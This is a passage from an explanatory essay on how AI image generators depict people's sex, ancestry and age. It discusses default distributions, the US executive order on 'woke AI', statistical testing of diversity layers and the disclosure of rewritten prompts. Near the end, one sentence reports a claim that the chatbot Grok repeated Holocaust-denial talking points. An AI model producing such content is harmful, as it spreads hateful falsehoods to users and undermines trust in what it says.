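evenness ≤ −[a × ln a + (1 − a) × ln((1 − a) / 3)] / ln 4

| Accuracy | Highest possible evenness |
|---|---|
| 25% | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.90 |
| 75% | 0.60 |
| 90% | 0.31 |
| 100% | 0 |

This limit holds for many answers to one question with one right option. It doesn't apply to a single answer, which has no spread to measure, or to a list whose members can all be right. For example, a list of four physicists from four ethnic groups can have 100% accuracy and an evenness of 1.

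The fairness score is also a poor measure of representational diversity. It combines evenness with a measure of whether the model gives the same mix of answers when asked for the highest rate as when asked for the lowest. A model that always answered "male" would have an evenness of zero but a perfect fairness score, and an image generator that drew only white men could get the same result.

### What text can do that a picture can't

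Outside a multiple-choice test, a language model doesn't have to guess which of four strangers shoplifted. It can say that the descriptions give no evidence of who did it. It can also give more than one answer. Wang and colleagues cite Google Translate, which offers both "she is a doctor" and "he is a doctor" for a Turkish sentence that doesn't specify sex.

A picture has to show a particular person. A writer describing a Roman garrison in Britain can mention soldiers from North Africa and add that no record gives their skin colour, but an illustrator has to choose a colour for every face. Text can also describe rare cases without exaggerating how common they were. A writer can mention the German army's Indian volunteers and say how few there were in one sentence, whereas a picture of six soldiers that includes one volunteer makes such volunteers look common.

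A model can likewise add a note to a list of physicists saying that the selection is meant to cover several countries and periods. The reader can then ask for a different selection or look up each name to check that the person was a physicist.

These advantages disappear if the model confidently states a false balance. Such errors may also be harder to spot in text than in images. Almost anyone would question a picture of a female pope, but a sentence saying that any citizen can stand for a reserved seat in India looks ordinary to a reader who doesn't know the law.

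## What should the rule say, and who should decide it?

A rule for depicting people must cover both the traits a request fixes and those it leaves open. Identifying the fixed traits is mostly a matter of careful reading and history, but choosing what to show for the rest is a matter of values. People who agree entirely on how a model should depict popes can therefore still disagree on how it should depict doctors.

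### An order of precedence

A developer can write the rule as three steps and apply them to each trait separately:

1. If the user's own words state the trait, follow them.
2. Otherwise, if the request names a time, place or role that limits the trait, follow the record.
3. If the trait is still open, draw it from a default target distribution.

Google and OpenAI have both endorsed most of this. Google's Raghavan promised accuracy to users who specify a type of person or a historical setting, and a range of people to everyone else, but he didn't say whether the user's wording or historical accuracy takes priority when they conflict. OpenAI's policy is to follow the traits a user states, even when the result is historically inaccurate.

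The obvious objection to ranking the user's own words above historical accuracy is that pictures get shared. Someone who asks for a Black woman signing the Declaration of Independence knows what they asked for, but a stranger who sees the picture later may not. However, a system that put history first would refuse illustrators of alternative histories and theatre companies that cast without regard to race. The ranking seems right to me only if "the user's own words" means the text the user typed. If it includes text that the product's software added, a hidden instruction to show diverse people would outrank the facts, which is how rewritten prompts produce inaccurate pictures in the first place.

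For the second step, the simplest method removes the impossible groups from the default and scales up the rest:

target share of a group = its default share / total default share of all possible groups

If the default gives four ancestries 25% each and the record rules out one, the other three get a third each. This works for the signers, where only one group is left, but it fails badly for the German soldier. The army had European, Indian, Arab and Central Asian soldiers, so all four groups are possible, and equal shares would show three-quarters of the soldiers as foreign volunteers from outside Europe. Where the record gives proportions, even rough ones, they should replace the default. If 1% of soldiers were such volunteers (an invented figure), about one in every 25 batches of four pictures would include one.

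OpenAI's test for ahistorical pictures allows no variation. That works for the founding fathers, but it would count every picture of an Indian volunteer as an error.

If a model's output for "a German soldier in 1943" must match the real demographic proportions, its output for "a doctor" need not, even though the figures for doctors are much better known, because "a doctor" doesn't specify a definite population. "A doctor in Ohio in 2025" does, so the figures for Ohio would apply.

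| Request | Fixed by the wording | Fixed by time, place or role | Left to the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a doctor" | Nothing | Nothing | Sex, ancestry, adult age |
| "a Black teacher in a classroom" | Ancestry | Nothing | Sex, adult age |
| "a German soldier in 1943" | Nothing | Sex; ancestry, with rare exceptions | Build, age within military limits |
| "a signer of the US Declaration of Independence" | Nothing | Sex, ancestry, age from 26 to 70 | Build, pose |
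| "a Roman soldier on Hadrian's Wall" | Nothing | Sex; some possible origins, but not their shares | Build, age within military limits |

The soldier on Hadrian's Wall is the hard case because nobody knows the mix of origins along the Wall as a whole. An inscription places a North African unit at one fort, so a request that names that fort in the third century has a fairly good answer. Where the mix is unknown, the rule shouldn't treat origin as an open trait and use equal shares, because missing records don't make every group equally likely. A cautious system would show only origins that some evidence supports, vary them across pictures, and add a note that the proportions are a guess.

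### Five defaults for "a doctor"

The candidates for the third step are equal shares, the world's population, the population of the user's country, the profession's actual make-up, and whatever the model draws without adjustment. The United States has good figures for comparing them. According to the Association of American Medical Colleges' *U.S. Physician Workforce Data Dashboard 2026 Key Findings* (2026), 39.2% of active physicians in 2025 were women. By race, 55.8% were white, 20.2% Asian, 6.8% Hispanic and 5.4% Black, with 8.5% unknown.

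*Changing face of America revealed by Census Bureau* (Schneider, 2025) puts the white share of the general US population at 56.3%. The other US population figures below are rounded from general census knowledge. The world row comes from *All countries*, a table of United Nations estimates published by INED, France's demographic institute. The table counts people by region, so I used Europe, Northern America and Oceania to stand in for "white", Africa for "Black", and Latin America for "Hispanic". This is crude because millions of people in each region belong to other groups.

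| Default (people per 100 pictures) | Women | White | Black | Asian | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares of four groups | 50 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| World population | 50 | 14 | 19 | 59 | 8 |
| US population | 50 | 56 | 12 | 6 | 20 |
| US doctors | 39 | 56 | 5 | 20 | 7 |

The last two rows have almost the same share of white people, though the doctors' figure would be 61% if those of unknown race had the same racial mix as the rest. The rows differ mainly in the shares of other groups. Matching the population instead of the profession would more than double the number of Black doctors shown, nearly triple the number of Hispanic doctors and remove about two thirds of the Asian doctors.

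Equal shares also depend on how the groups are divided. OpenAI's 2025 test uses seven categories, three of which are East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian. Equal shares would make 43% of doctors Asian and 14% white.

Total variation distance shows how far apart the possible targets are. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares, or the fraction of pictures that would have to change for one set to match the other. For the four groups in the table, the distance from the make-up of US doctors is 0.38 for equal shares, 0.49 for the world's population and 0.20 for the US population. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* uses the same measure to compare models with US census data. The two closest models, Flux Schnell and Imagen 4 Fast, were on average 0.310 and 0.312 away. The categories and prompts differ, so the comparison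 is loose, but the figures suggest that the choice of target can matter as much as how closely a model matches it. The paper notes that such a score assumes a desired distribution.

The profession's make-up also varies by specialty and place, so it doesn't provide a single target. In the AAMC figures, women are 67.2% of US paediatricians and 7.0% of orthopaedic surgeons, and their share of all doctors runs from 28.1% in Utah to 51.3% in the District of Columbia. In Britain, women outnumber men among doctors, as the General Medical Council, which registers doctors, announced in *More female than male doctors for first time ever in the UK*. Doctors from ethnic minorities also outnumber white doctors there. A default that matched the profession in the user's country would therefore show clearly different sets of doctors to British and American users.

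The model's untouched output has no row in the table because it changes with the model. *Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence* (2026) compared pictures of critical-care doctors with the real US workforce:

| | Adult critical care, % women | Paediatric critical care, % women |
|---|---|---|
| Real attending physicians | 27.3 | 49.6 |
| Midjourney 6.0 | 9.3 | 20.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 19.7 | 60.3 |
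| DALL·E 3 | 78.3 | 77.3 |

DALL·E 3 has been adjusted, since OpenAI built it to work with a prompt rewriter, and Midjourney is a closed product that may have its own adjustments. Still, none of these figures looks like a natural baseline. DALL·E 3's figures also conflict with OpenAI's own test, in which the model drew mostly men.

Age gets much less attention than sex or race. *Visual representation bias in artificial intelligence–generated depictions* (2026) examined 4,400 pictures of anaesthesia, pain and intensive-care staff from four models and found that people over 60 made up less than 3%. Almost a quarter of active US physicians are 65 or older.

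### Variety or real proportions?

OpenAI defends a varied default, in which the model fills in unstated details with a relevant range of possibilities, not just the most common demographics. It adds that no single balance is correct. The best argument for this default is that variety doesn't reduce accuracy when the request is open, while the skew it replaces can be worse than the real one. In the study of anaesthesia and intensive-care staff, men made up as much as 90% of the people pictured in leadership roles. A school that used such pictures in a careers leaflet would suggest to girls that running a department is a job for men.

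Critics can answer that a varied default misleads in the other direction. If a quarter of the doctors in pictures are Black, a viewer might conclude that American medicine has no trouble recruiting Black doctors, when they are about one in nineteen. Defenders reply that nobody reads an illustration as a statistic. If they are right, a skewed set of pictures also does less harm, which weakens their own case. The dispute depends on what people learn from seeing many such pictures, which audits that count faces don't measure.

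The argument for real-world proportions is that anyone can check them against a public source, so they depend less on the developer's taste. Several medical audits use this standard. *Demographic Disparities in AI-Generated Versus Search-Engine-Sourced Images of Ophthalmologists* (2026) qualifies the argument because whether a picture is biased depends on its use, such as showing the profession as it is now. In that study, 69% of the ophthalmologists in the AI pictures were men, compared with 73% of real US ophthalmologists. Someone who wants balance rather than accuracy would count this small error as a small improvement.

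Matching the real workforce can make pictures both more accurate and more varied, and it would have done so for the two image generators tested in *Seeing Is Believing?* (2025). They drew men in 82% of their pictures of specialty doctors, compared with 47% in the National Health Service workforce data for England, and neither drew a single female general practitioner. The usual objection is that matching the workforce preserves past exclusion. A set of 100 orthopaedic surgeons would include only seven women, but neither generator drew any.

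A rule that requires accuracy also has to specify which group the output should match. In adult critical care, women are 27.3% of attending physicians but 34.7% of trainees, so a picture of the profession today differs from one of the profession as it will soon be. A developer can address this by naming the source, the year and the group it covers, but someone still has to choose them.

Google and OpenAI both have users all over the world but drew different conclusions from this. Google's Raghavan took it as a reason to show each user a range of people. In 2025, OpenAI's eventual goal was to fit its responses to open requests to each user's location, which could mean showing very little range in a country with a fairly uniform population. OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 doesn't mention that goal.

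### Disclosure and choice

A third position objects to adjustments that the user can't see, whatever the proportions. The legal scholar Rozenshtein (2025) gives the most careful version in *Evaluating the "Woke AI" Executive Order*. He thinks "strong" neutrality, a view from nowhere, is impossible because every choice of training data and feedback embeds values. He still considers "weak" neutrality reasonable, meaning that a system shouldn't take firm, unsolicited stances on contested issues, especially without telling the user. Applied to pictures, the argument is that people who know about an adjustment can discount it or ask for something else.

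Some people go further and oppose any adjustment, because they assume that unadjusted output is neutral. Balestri's audit is good evidence against that assumption. The two systems he audited had such different defaults that he treats neutral prompts as a way to reveal how a model depicts people by default. This evidence doesn't count against Rozenshtein's version, which relies only on the claim that deliberate changes should be visible.

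Nizam and Davis would let the user decide. In their system, the user picks equal shares, the statistics for a country or the world, or a custom mix. The software then splits the pictures between versions of the prompt, such as "a doctor who is Asian", and logs the target so that others can check it. Where the target is a set of skin tones, the error is the sum of the squared differences between the shares requested and the shares obtained. If a user asks for equal thirds of light, medium and dark skin and gets 60%, 30% and 10%, the error is:

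(0.60 − 0.33)² + (0.30 − 0.33)² + (0.10 − 0.33)² ≈ 0.13

The check is weaker when the target comes from workforce statistics, because those statistics use racial categories, while Nizam and Davis measure skin tone and decline to guess race from a face. They can show that the pictures moved in the expected direction, but not that the pictures match the workforce.

Small batches cause another difficulty, because the system rounds each group's share of the pictures to a whole number. For four US doctors, the Black share is 0.2 of a picture, which rounds to zero, so a product that applied this rule to every batch of four would never show a Black doctor. If each picture were instead drawn at random from the target distribution, about 20% of batches would include at least one. A rule for a consumer product should therefore specify random draws or require a running count across batches.

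A more basic objection to user choice is that most people never open the settings, so somebody still has to choose the default. Users may also choose a target that others find offensive, and Nizam and Davis acknowledge that their system doesn't prevent this. They argue that reasonable people disagree about the right target, so it is better to write the choice down where others can contest it. A user who wants only white doctors can also already ask for them in the prompt.

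A product can offer disclosure and user choice with any set of proportions, but its developer still has to choose a default for people who express no preference. I would use a varied default for illustrations and switch to real proportions when the request includes the word "typical" or names a population. A developer who can't choose could mix the two, as recommender systems do when they blend a user's history with a general distribution. An even mix of equal shares and the US workforce would make about 44% of doctors white, 24% Asian, 16% Black and 16% Hispanic. This mix isn't demonstrably correct, but a developer can state it in one line and test the model's output against it.

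### Executive Order 14319 as a specification

The US government has written a rule of its own, for the AI it buys. President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), on 23 July 2025, and the Federal Register printed it five days later. It tells federal agencies to buy only language models developed under two principles:

- Truth-seeking. Models must answer truthfully when a user wants factual information or analysis. They must put "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
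- Ideological neutrality. Developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model, except where the user's prompt calls for them or the user can readily find out about them.

The order's leading example, though unnamed, is plainly Gemini. The order describes a model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings "when prompted for images". It attributes these changes to training that put diversity requirements ahead of accuracy, but hidden prompt rewriting is the more likely cause.

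The order may not cover image generators. It defines a large language model as one that generates "natural-language responses to user prompts", which describes a chatbot but not a separate image model such as Imagen 2, which is behind Gemini's pictures. It is less clear whether the definition covers a system like 4o image generation, where one model produces both text and pictures.

The order left other kinds of AI to later guidance, which Vought (2025), the director of the White House budget office, issued in December 2025 as *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. The guidance requires the new contract terms for language models and lets agencies decide whether to apply them to other models. For image generators, the kind of product behind the order's best-known example, agencies need only use the guidance "where practicable" when they ask vendors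 for documentation.

Suppose an agency applied the order's two principles to pictures. The signer of the Declaration is an easy case, at least if a request for a picture counts as a request for factual information, because historical accuracy then requires a white man. The soldier on Hadrian's Wall fits the clause on uncertainty fairly well. If a user explicitly asks for a Black woman signing the Declaration, the neutrality principle allows the picture because the user prompted the departure from history. Accuracy would forbid it only if the user wanted it as fact, and the order doesn't rank the two principles when they conflict.

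The order's largest gap is that it sets no default for prompts like "a doctor". Its opening section condemns "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs". Read literally, that covers any diversity layer, including one that raised the share of women Midjourney shows in adult critical care from 9.3% to the true 27.3%. The order treats changes to representation as the opposite of accuracy, but this change would make the output more accurate.

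The operative text is more lenient. A developer may keep a varied default, even if it counts as an ideological judgment, as long as users can readily find out about it. Vendors can meet the neutrality principle through disclosure, which Rozenshtein calls a low bar for compliance. He also points out that the fierce language about diversity is mostly in the opening section, which is purportedly non-binding. Vought's version of the neutrality principle drops the order's phrase "such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

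### Who decides what is true or neutral?

Rozenshtein mostly approves of the principles, especially the duty to acknowledge uncertainty. His main complaint about the truth-seeking principle is the word "objective", which he would replace with verifiability and openness about sources.

Others doubt that the government should be the judge. The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, argues that the order would in practice make companies conform to the administration's ideology, because agencies would apply their own definitions of truth and neutrality. Rozenshtein, however, makes the legal argument that the government is only a customer setting specifications for what it buys. He concedes that a company might find it impractical to maintain one model for the government and another for the public, and that the government's preferences would then reach everyone. He thinks separate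 fine-tuned versions make this less likely.

A critic quoted in News From The States asks "who decides?" which training data is too ideological to keep. That worry is partly misplaced, because the order doesn't require anyone to filter training data. The article makes the better point that much of what American school textbooks presented as fact in the 1980s is now out of date. A rule that requires historical accuracy therefore needs a way to update what counts as accurate, as the changing account of the Beachy Head Woman shows.

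Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, argues that a language model has no mechanism for determining whether an analysis is accurate. That is too strong, because systems that search for evidence before drawing make fewer factual errors, even if they still make plenty. Her objection to how the government checks compliance is more persuasive. Vendors largely evaluate themselves, and Vought's memo does not require independent evaluation of language models. She reports that a coalition including her own organisation warned the budget office that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, had broken the order by, among other things, repeating Holocaust-denial talking points. The administration continued to expand its use of Grok.

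If that account is right, the order's wording matters less than who applies it. A narrower rule would leave those people less discretion. An agency could require that pictures of present-day American doctors match the AAMC's figures to within five percentage points over 1,000 images, or that no picture of the signers include a woman. A vendor, a rival or a journalist could check either requirement without agreeing on what "objective" means.

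## How can a developer or an outsider test for the problem?

A test needs a fixed set of prompts, a written description of what each one should produce, and enough pictures to tell a fault from chance. A developer can also switch the diversity layer off and compare the results. Outsiders can rarely do this, so they can find errors but can't easily identify the cause.

### Building the test suite

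The suite needs five kinds of request, because a product can pass on one and fail on another.

| Kind of request | Example | Failures to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Open | "a doctor" | A much narrower mix than the product's target, over many pictures |
| Explicit trait | "a Black teacher in a classroom" | A teacher of another ancestry; no variation in sex or age; a refusal |
| Historical, one possible group | "a signer of the US Declaration of Independence" | Any woman, or any man who doesn't look white |
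| Historical, mixed group | "a cowboy on a cattle drive in the 1870s" | No Black or Mexican cowboys, or far too many |
| Disputed | "a Roman soldier on Hadrian's Wall" | Anyone the evidence rules out, such as a woman |

The tester should write down the expected answer and its source before generating anything, since it is tempting afterwards to accept an odd result. The expected answers come from the rule the product is supposed to follow. If that rule puts the user's own words first, the tests should also check that a request for an image of a Black woman signing the Declaration of Independence produces that image.

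Prompts that specify a trait need a version for each group. Testing only prompts for a Black teacher would have missed Gemini's refusals to draw white couples. The results also need a separate column for refusals, because a refused prompt produces no false pictures and would otherwise look like a success.

For mixed groups, the expected count is a range. If a quarter of cowboys were Black, 100 accurate pictures of one cowboy each would usually include between 17 and 33 Black men, and uncertainty about the historical share widens that range. If 1% of German soldiers in 1943 were volunteers from outside Europe (an invented figure), 100 accurate pictures of one soldier each would include none of them 37% of the time, so their absence isn't a fault. Five or more would appear by chance only about one time in 300.

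Nobody knows the right proportions for the disputed cases, so the tester can only check whether the output includes people the evidence rules out. Scoring these cases separately keeps disagreements about them from affecting the main result.

### Prompts that differ in one detail

Pairs of prompts show whether a system responds to a constraint or just happens to satisfy it. One pair might change the date and another the role:

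- "a US senator in 1850" and "a US senator in 2025"
- "a pope in St Peter's Square" and "a tourist in St Peter's Square"

One test is to ask a system for pictures of US senators in 1850 and in 2025. Only the date in the prompt should change, because other wording can matter too. Balestri's audit got very different results from "a human being" and "someone". Every senator in 1850 was a white man, while about a quarter of senators in 2025 were women. A system that draws women 40% of the time for both dates is ignoring the date. If it draws only men for both, it gets 1850 right, but probably because it always draws senators as men.

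### With the diversity layer on and off

A developer can run every prompt both ways, using the same starting noise where the design allows it, and compare the error rates.

| Layer off | Layer on | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | False | The layer causes the error |
| False | False | The model makes the error unaided, and the layer doesn't correct it |
| False | Accurate | The layer supplies a fact that the model lacked or ignored |
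| Too narrow | Too narrow | The layer doesn't trigger, or is too weak |

An outsider has to rely on indirect evidence. Some interfaces return the rewritten prompt, as DALL·E 3's did, and a phrase such as "a diverse group" in that text is good evidence that the rewriting is the cause. An outsider can also compare two products built on the same model, as Tom's Guide did with Gemini and ImageFX, although the products may differ in other ways. Companies can change hidden instructions without telling anyone, so an outsider should run both tests in a comparison on the same day and record the date.

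### How many pictures are enough

Suppose a tester generates 100 pictures of a signer and finds no errors. The true error rate could still be about 3%, because a system with that rate would produce 100 clean pictures in a row nearly 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). In general, the highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence after n clean pictures is:

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Pictures without an error | Highest plausible error rate |
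|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single error in 100 pictures raises the limit from 3.0% to 4.7%.

Open requests need large samples as well. Gupta and Brown treated 16 of their 80 combinations of model and occupation as only indicative, because those results fell within the margin of error of an even split. Cutting that margin from about ten percentage points to five takes 400 pictures per occupation instead of 100.

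These limits apply only to the prompt the tester used. Suppose 5% of historical prompts always produce a false picture, perhaps because a particular word triggers the diversity layer. A tester who picks one prompt at random and generates 300 pictures has a 95% chance of missing the problem. If the tester instead generates five pictures from each of 60 random prompts, the total is still 300, but the chance of missing the problem falls below 5% (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). If the faulty prompts fail only one time in five, that chance rises to about 13%, so generating several pictures per prompt still helps.

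In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 portraits for each of seven prompts with each of eight models, which gave very precise results for those prompts. Adding one word for a negative emotion, such as "sad" or "fearful", consistently moved the output towards white, middle-aged men. Someone who tested only the neutral prompt would have missed this, however many portraits they generated.

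### When the classifier is wrong

Large audits use software to label faces, and its mistakes matter much more in pictures of groups. Suppose a classifier has an independent 10% chance of mislabeling each face, and a picture shows five white signers. The chance that it labels all five correctly is 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, so it would label this accurate picture as racially mixed about 41% of the time.

If 30 pictures out of 1,000 contained a false signer, the classifier would also flag about 397 of the 970 accurate ones. At most 7% of the flagged pictures would contain a real error. A classifier can therefore pick out pictures for a person to check, but the share it flags isn't an error rate.

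FairFace, which DoFaiR used, is one of the most common classifiers in this field. Kärkkäinen and Joo (2021), in *FairFace*, trained it on 108,501 photographs balanced across seven racial groups. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön (2026), in *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, tested its accuracy on generated pictures, using 1,832 faces from prompts such as "a group of three Black women". They also tested DeepFace, the classifier that Gupta and Brown used.

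| Classifier and faces | Source | Race, % correct | Gender, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace, photographs from its own collection | Kärkkäinen and Joo | 93.7 (white), 75.4 (other groups) | about 94 |
| FairFace, other photographs, four categories | Wei and colleagues | 90.0 | 97.0 |
| FairFace, generated groups, four categories | Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön | 95.7 | 99.7 |
| DeepFace, the same generated groups | Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön | 87.7 | 92.7 |

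At an error rate of 4.3%, FairFace would make about 20% of uniform groups of five look mixed. DeepFace would do so for 48%.

Even the 20% may be optimistic. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön left out Latino and Middle Eastern people, whom classifiers often confuse with other groups. Wei and colleagues grouped them with Indian people as "Others". When their prompts asked for happy white people, FairFace labelled the faces white only 70% of the time. It rarely labelled them Asian, so most of the rest probably went into "Others". At 70% per face, FairFace would label all five people white in only 17% of pictures of five white signers.

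Newer classifiers haven't solved this problem. *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* (2025) reports 95.84% accuracy on four ethnic groups. At that rate, about 20% of groups of five faces that share one ethnicity would still look mixed. A classifier in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) reached 87.3% with finer categories, and mostly confused East Asian with Southeast Asian faces. Historical prompts may be harder to test because they often produce black-and-white pictures, and *Text-to-Image Representativity Fairness Evaluation Framework* (2024) found that DeepFace had trouble classifying race in greyscale images. A tester should therefore check the classifier on pictures in the same style as the test pictures.

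Sex is much easier to test. At 99.7% accuracy, FairFace would misclassify a group of five men as mixed only 1.5% of the time. Prompts for groups of only one sex, such as the popes and the senators of 1850, therefore give the most reliable automated results.

Pictures without a detectable face can also distort the count. In Wei and colleagues' study, the face detector rejected 29% of one model's pictures of fearful people, often because the people had their hands over their faces. The researchers replaced those pictures and published the rejection rates, which lets readers judge whether the replacements could have changed the result.

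### What human labels can add

An invented person has no actual ancestry or gender identity. Even for real photographs, FairFace's training labels record what crowdworkers thought people looked like, and two of the three workers had to agree. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) therefore treats accuracy on those photographs as agreement with the annotators. Appearance is still worth measuring because viewers react to it, but testers should report that a person "appears to be a woman" and make no claim about identity.

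People have trouble with some of the same faces as the software. Wei and colleagues asked 19 people to label 300 generated faces. The raters' labels matched the group named in the prompt for 97% of Black faces, 96% of Asian faces and 89% of white faces, but the raters often confused Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces with one another. They labelled Middle Eastern faces as Indian more often than as Middle Eastern.

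A rater who identifies race from faces alone with 89% accuracy would mistake a group of five white people for a mixed group 44% of the time. Taking the majority view of three raters would cut this to about 16% if their mistakes were independent. The actual gain would be smaller because raters tend to misjudge the same ambiguous faces. Raters should have a "can't tell" option, and the tester should publish how often raters disagreed.

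Measuring skin tone, as Nizam and Davis do, works for checking the range of people in pictures of doctors, but it can't check whether pictures are accurate for many historical requests. Kärkkäinen and Joo found that skin colour doesn't distinguish white from East Asian faces, and it also changes with the lighting.

### Automated fact checks

Checking a picture by asking a vision-language model questions about it, as FAGER does, is called visual question answering. Lim, Choi and Shim (2025), in *Evaluating Image Hallucination in Text-to-Image Generation with Question-Answering*, used it to build a benchmark called I-HallA:

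1. Ten graduate students took 200 prompts from science and history textbooks, along with a real picture for each.
2. GPT-4o explained what was right in the real picture and wrong in a generated one, and the students corrected its explanations.
3. GPT-4o turned the explanations into five multiple-choice questions per prompt, such as one about the pattern on a prehistoric pot.
4. To score a picture, GPT-4o answers the five questions by looking at it. The score is the share of correct answers.

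These are some of the history results:

| Pictures | Average score | Share with all five answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.579 | 0.110 |
| DALL·E 3 | 0.666 | 0.133 |
| Real pictures | 0.873 | 0.533 |

Nearly half of the real pictures failed the strict version, so a failure doesn't prove that a picture is false. Anyone using this method should ask the same questions about real pictures and treat the real pictures' score as the practical maximum. The scores for the generated pictures seem to show each model at its worst, because the students kept the most obviously wrong of ten attempts.

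Specific questions matter because GPT-4o was poor at spotting errors without them. When the researchers asked it whether DALL·E 3's inaccurate pictures of history were factual, it wrongly accepted 36 out of 100 in at least four of five attempts.

*T2I-FactualBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2024) also gives the checker a reference picture. It has 3,000 prompts about 1,600 specific subjects, including 132 people and 40 events. GPT-4o compares each generated picture with the reference and marks its shape, colour, texture and details as right or wrong. It also judges whether the subject is doing what the prompt asked and whether several subjects fit together properly. On the simplest prompts, Stable Diffusion 3.5 scored 46.2% and DALL·E 3 scored 55.5%, but the researchers couldn't test DALL·E 3 on people because its policy restricted such pictures.

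The checker's accuracy scores had a rank correlation of 0.568 with human judgements, where 1 would mean identical rankings, and this fell to 0.442 without the reference picture. I-HallA's much higher figure of 0.95 comes from only ten pictures, scored by 53 people. Huang, He and colleagues used 900 validation samples, so their lower figure is probably a better guide to how such a checker performs on varied material. Both benchmarks used GPT-4o, so a tester with a newer model should repeat the comparison with human judgements.

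Neither benchmark focuses on sex or ancestry, so a tester has to write those questions. One question about the signers might be "How many of the people at the table appear to be women?", with zero as the correct answer. The tester also has to choose reference pictures carefully when the group was mixed, because a checker given one photograph of a white cowboy may mark a Black cowboy as an error.

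### Asking people which set is more varied

People judge variety unreliably unless the question names the kind of variety. Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, showed people two sets of pictures side by side and asked which was more diverse, starting with pairs for which the researchers had already decided the right answer.

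| Question | Sets of 4 pictures, % correct | Sets of 8 pictures, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Which set is more diverse? | 30.0 | 26.7 |
| Which is more diverse in a named attribute, such as colour? | 82.5 | 53.3 |

The result in the first row is close to chance. Raters probably responded to any difference between the pictures, as ordinary MMR would. For sets of eight, asking raters to count the variants in each set before choosing raised their accuracy from 53.3% to 77.9%.

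The researchers then compared five image models on 86 combinations of subject and attribute, with five raters for each comparison. They collected 24,591 judgements, and the raters agreed closely. To rank two models, they counted how many combinations each one won and tested whether the split could be due to chance. If there were no ties, a model would need to win about 53 of the 86 to rank above the other. Imagen 3 and Flux 1.1 did best. The Vendi Score, a popular automatic measure of variety, matched the human verdict only about 65% of the time.

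The study covers food, nature and manufactured objects, so raters may not do as well with pictures of people. Its counting question would also need to change, because a set of seven men and one woman gets the same count, two sexes, as a set of four men and four women. For pictures of doctors, a tester should ask how many people appear to belong to each group.

### Reporting the two errors separately

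The final report needs at least two numbers: how often constrained requests produce a false person (over-diversification), and how far the mix on open requests falls short of the target (under-diversification). The second number depends on the target, which many audits set without explanation. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey of the field, criticises automated audits for using equal shares as the target without good justification.

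Small samples inflate the second number. Even if a system draws men and women equally often, a set of 20 pictures will differ from an even split by about nine percentage points on average. The tester should publish the unadjusted score with this chance level beside it.

Tests should also report sex and ancestry separately, because a combined score can rise while the imbalance in one of them remains. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön developed a method that changes each person in a group picture independently. For chief executives, it raised their combined measure of racial and gender variety within a picture from 0.385 to 0.793. The gender imbalance over the whole set stayed at 0.987, where 0 is an even split and values near 1 mean almost everyone is the same sex.

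Their study also distinguishes variety within each picture from balance across the whole set. Ten pictures, each showing four nurses, could be balanced overall if five showed only white nurses and five showed only Black nurses, but no single picture would be mixed. Methods that shift everyone in a picture toward the same group tend to produce this result.

An average of the two errors can hide either one, as DIVBENCH's F1 score does. This invented example shows how that could mislead a developer who is tuning a product:

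| Strength of the diversity layer | Constrained requests with a false person | Distance from target on open requests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 2% | 40% | 21% |
| Low | 3% | 22% | 12.5% |
| Medium | 9% | 12% | 10.5% |
| High | 30% | 4% | 17% |

The average favours the medium setting, even though moving there from the low setting triples the number of requests with a false person.

The developer can show the trade-off on a graph with one error on each axis, marking a point for every setting and joining the points into a curve. A second curve can show a layer that reads the request before it adds anything. If that curve is lower on both errors throughout, the second layer is better whatever the developer's priorities. If the curves cross, the developer has to decide how many inaccurate images of popes are acceptable in exchange for a wider range of doctors.

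## How can hidden changes be shown to users and buyers?

A company can disclose its diversity layer in several ways, from publishing a general policy to showing the exact words it added to one person's request. Each way provides different evidence, and none gives a full account of the layer.

| What the company provides | What people learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Published policy | The behaviour the company wants | Whether the product behaves that way |
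| System card | Test results for one version | Whatever the company didn't test or report, and later changes |
| Hidden instructions | The rule the language model receives | How reliably the model follows it |
| Rewritten prompt | The words added to one request | The rule behind them, and changes made elsewhere in the product |
| Off switch for rewriting | The difference that rewriting makes | Preferences learned in training |

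Suppose someone asks for a picture of a signer of the US Declaration of Independence and gets one of a Black woman. They could learn from OpenAI's policy that the company didn't intend this, since they hadn't asked for it, and from its 2025 system card that such errors were uncommon in the company's own test. The hidden instructions might contain a line that explains the picture, as the text extracted from ChatGPT in 2023 would have done.

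Only the rewritten prompt would show whether the software added "Black woman" to this request. If it did, the rewriter is at fault. If the request reached the image model unchanged, the cause is probably training, guidance or the choice among several pictures, and the prompt can't show which.

A company could publish every rewritten prompt and still have a strong hidden target. The model that Shen and colleagues fine-tuned drew a different mix of people from the same prompts. An off switch for the rewriter has the same limit, because it doesn't undo fine-tuning. But it does let outsiders compare output with the rewriter on and off, which otherwise only a developer can do.

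Companies can reasonably object to publishing their hidden instructions in full, because they may also contain safety rules that some people would try to evade. But companies could publish just the instructions on how to depict people.

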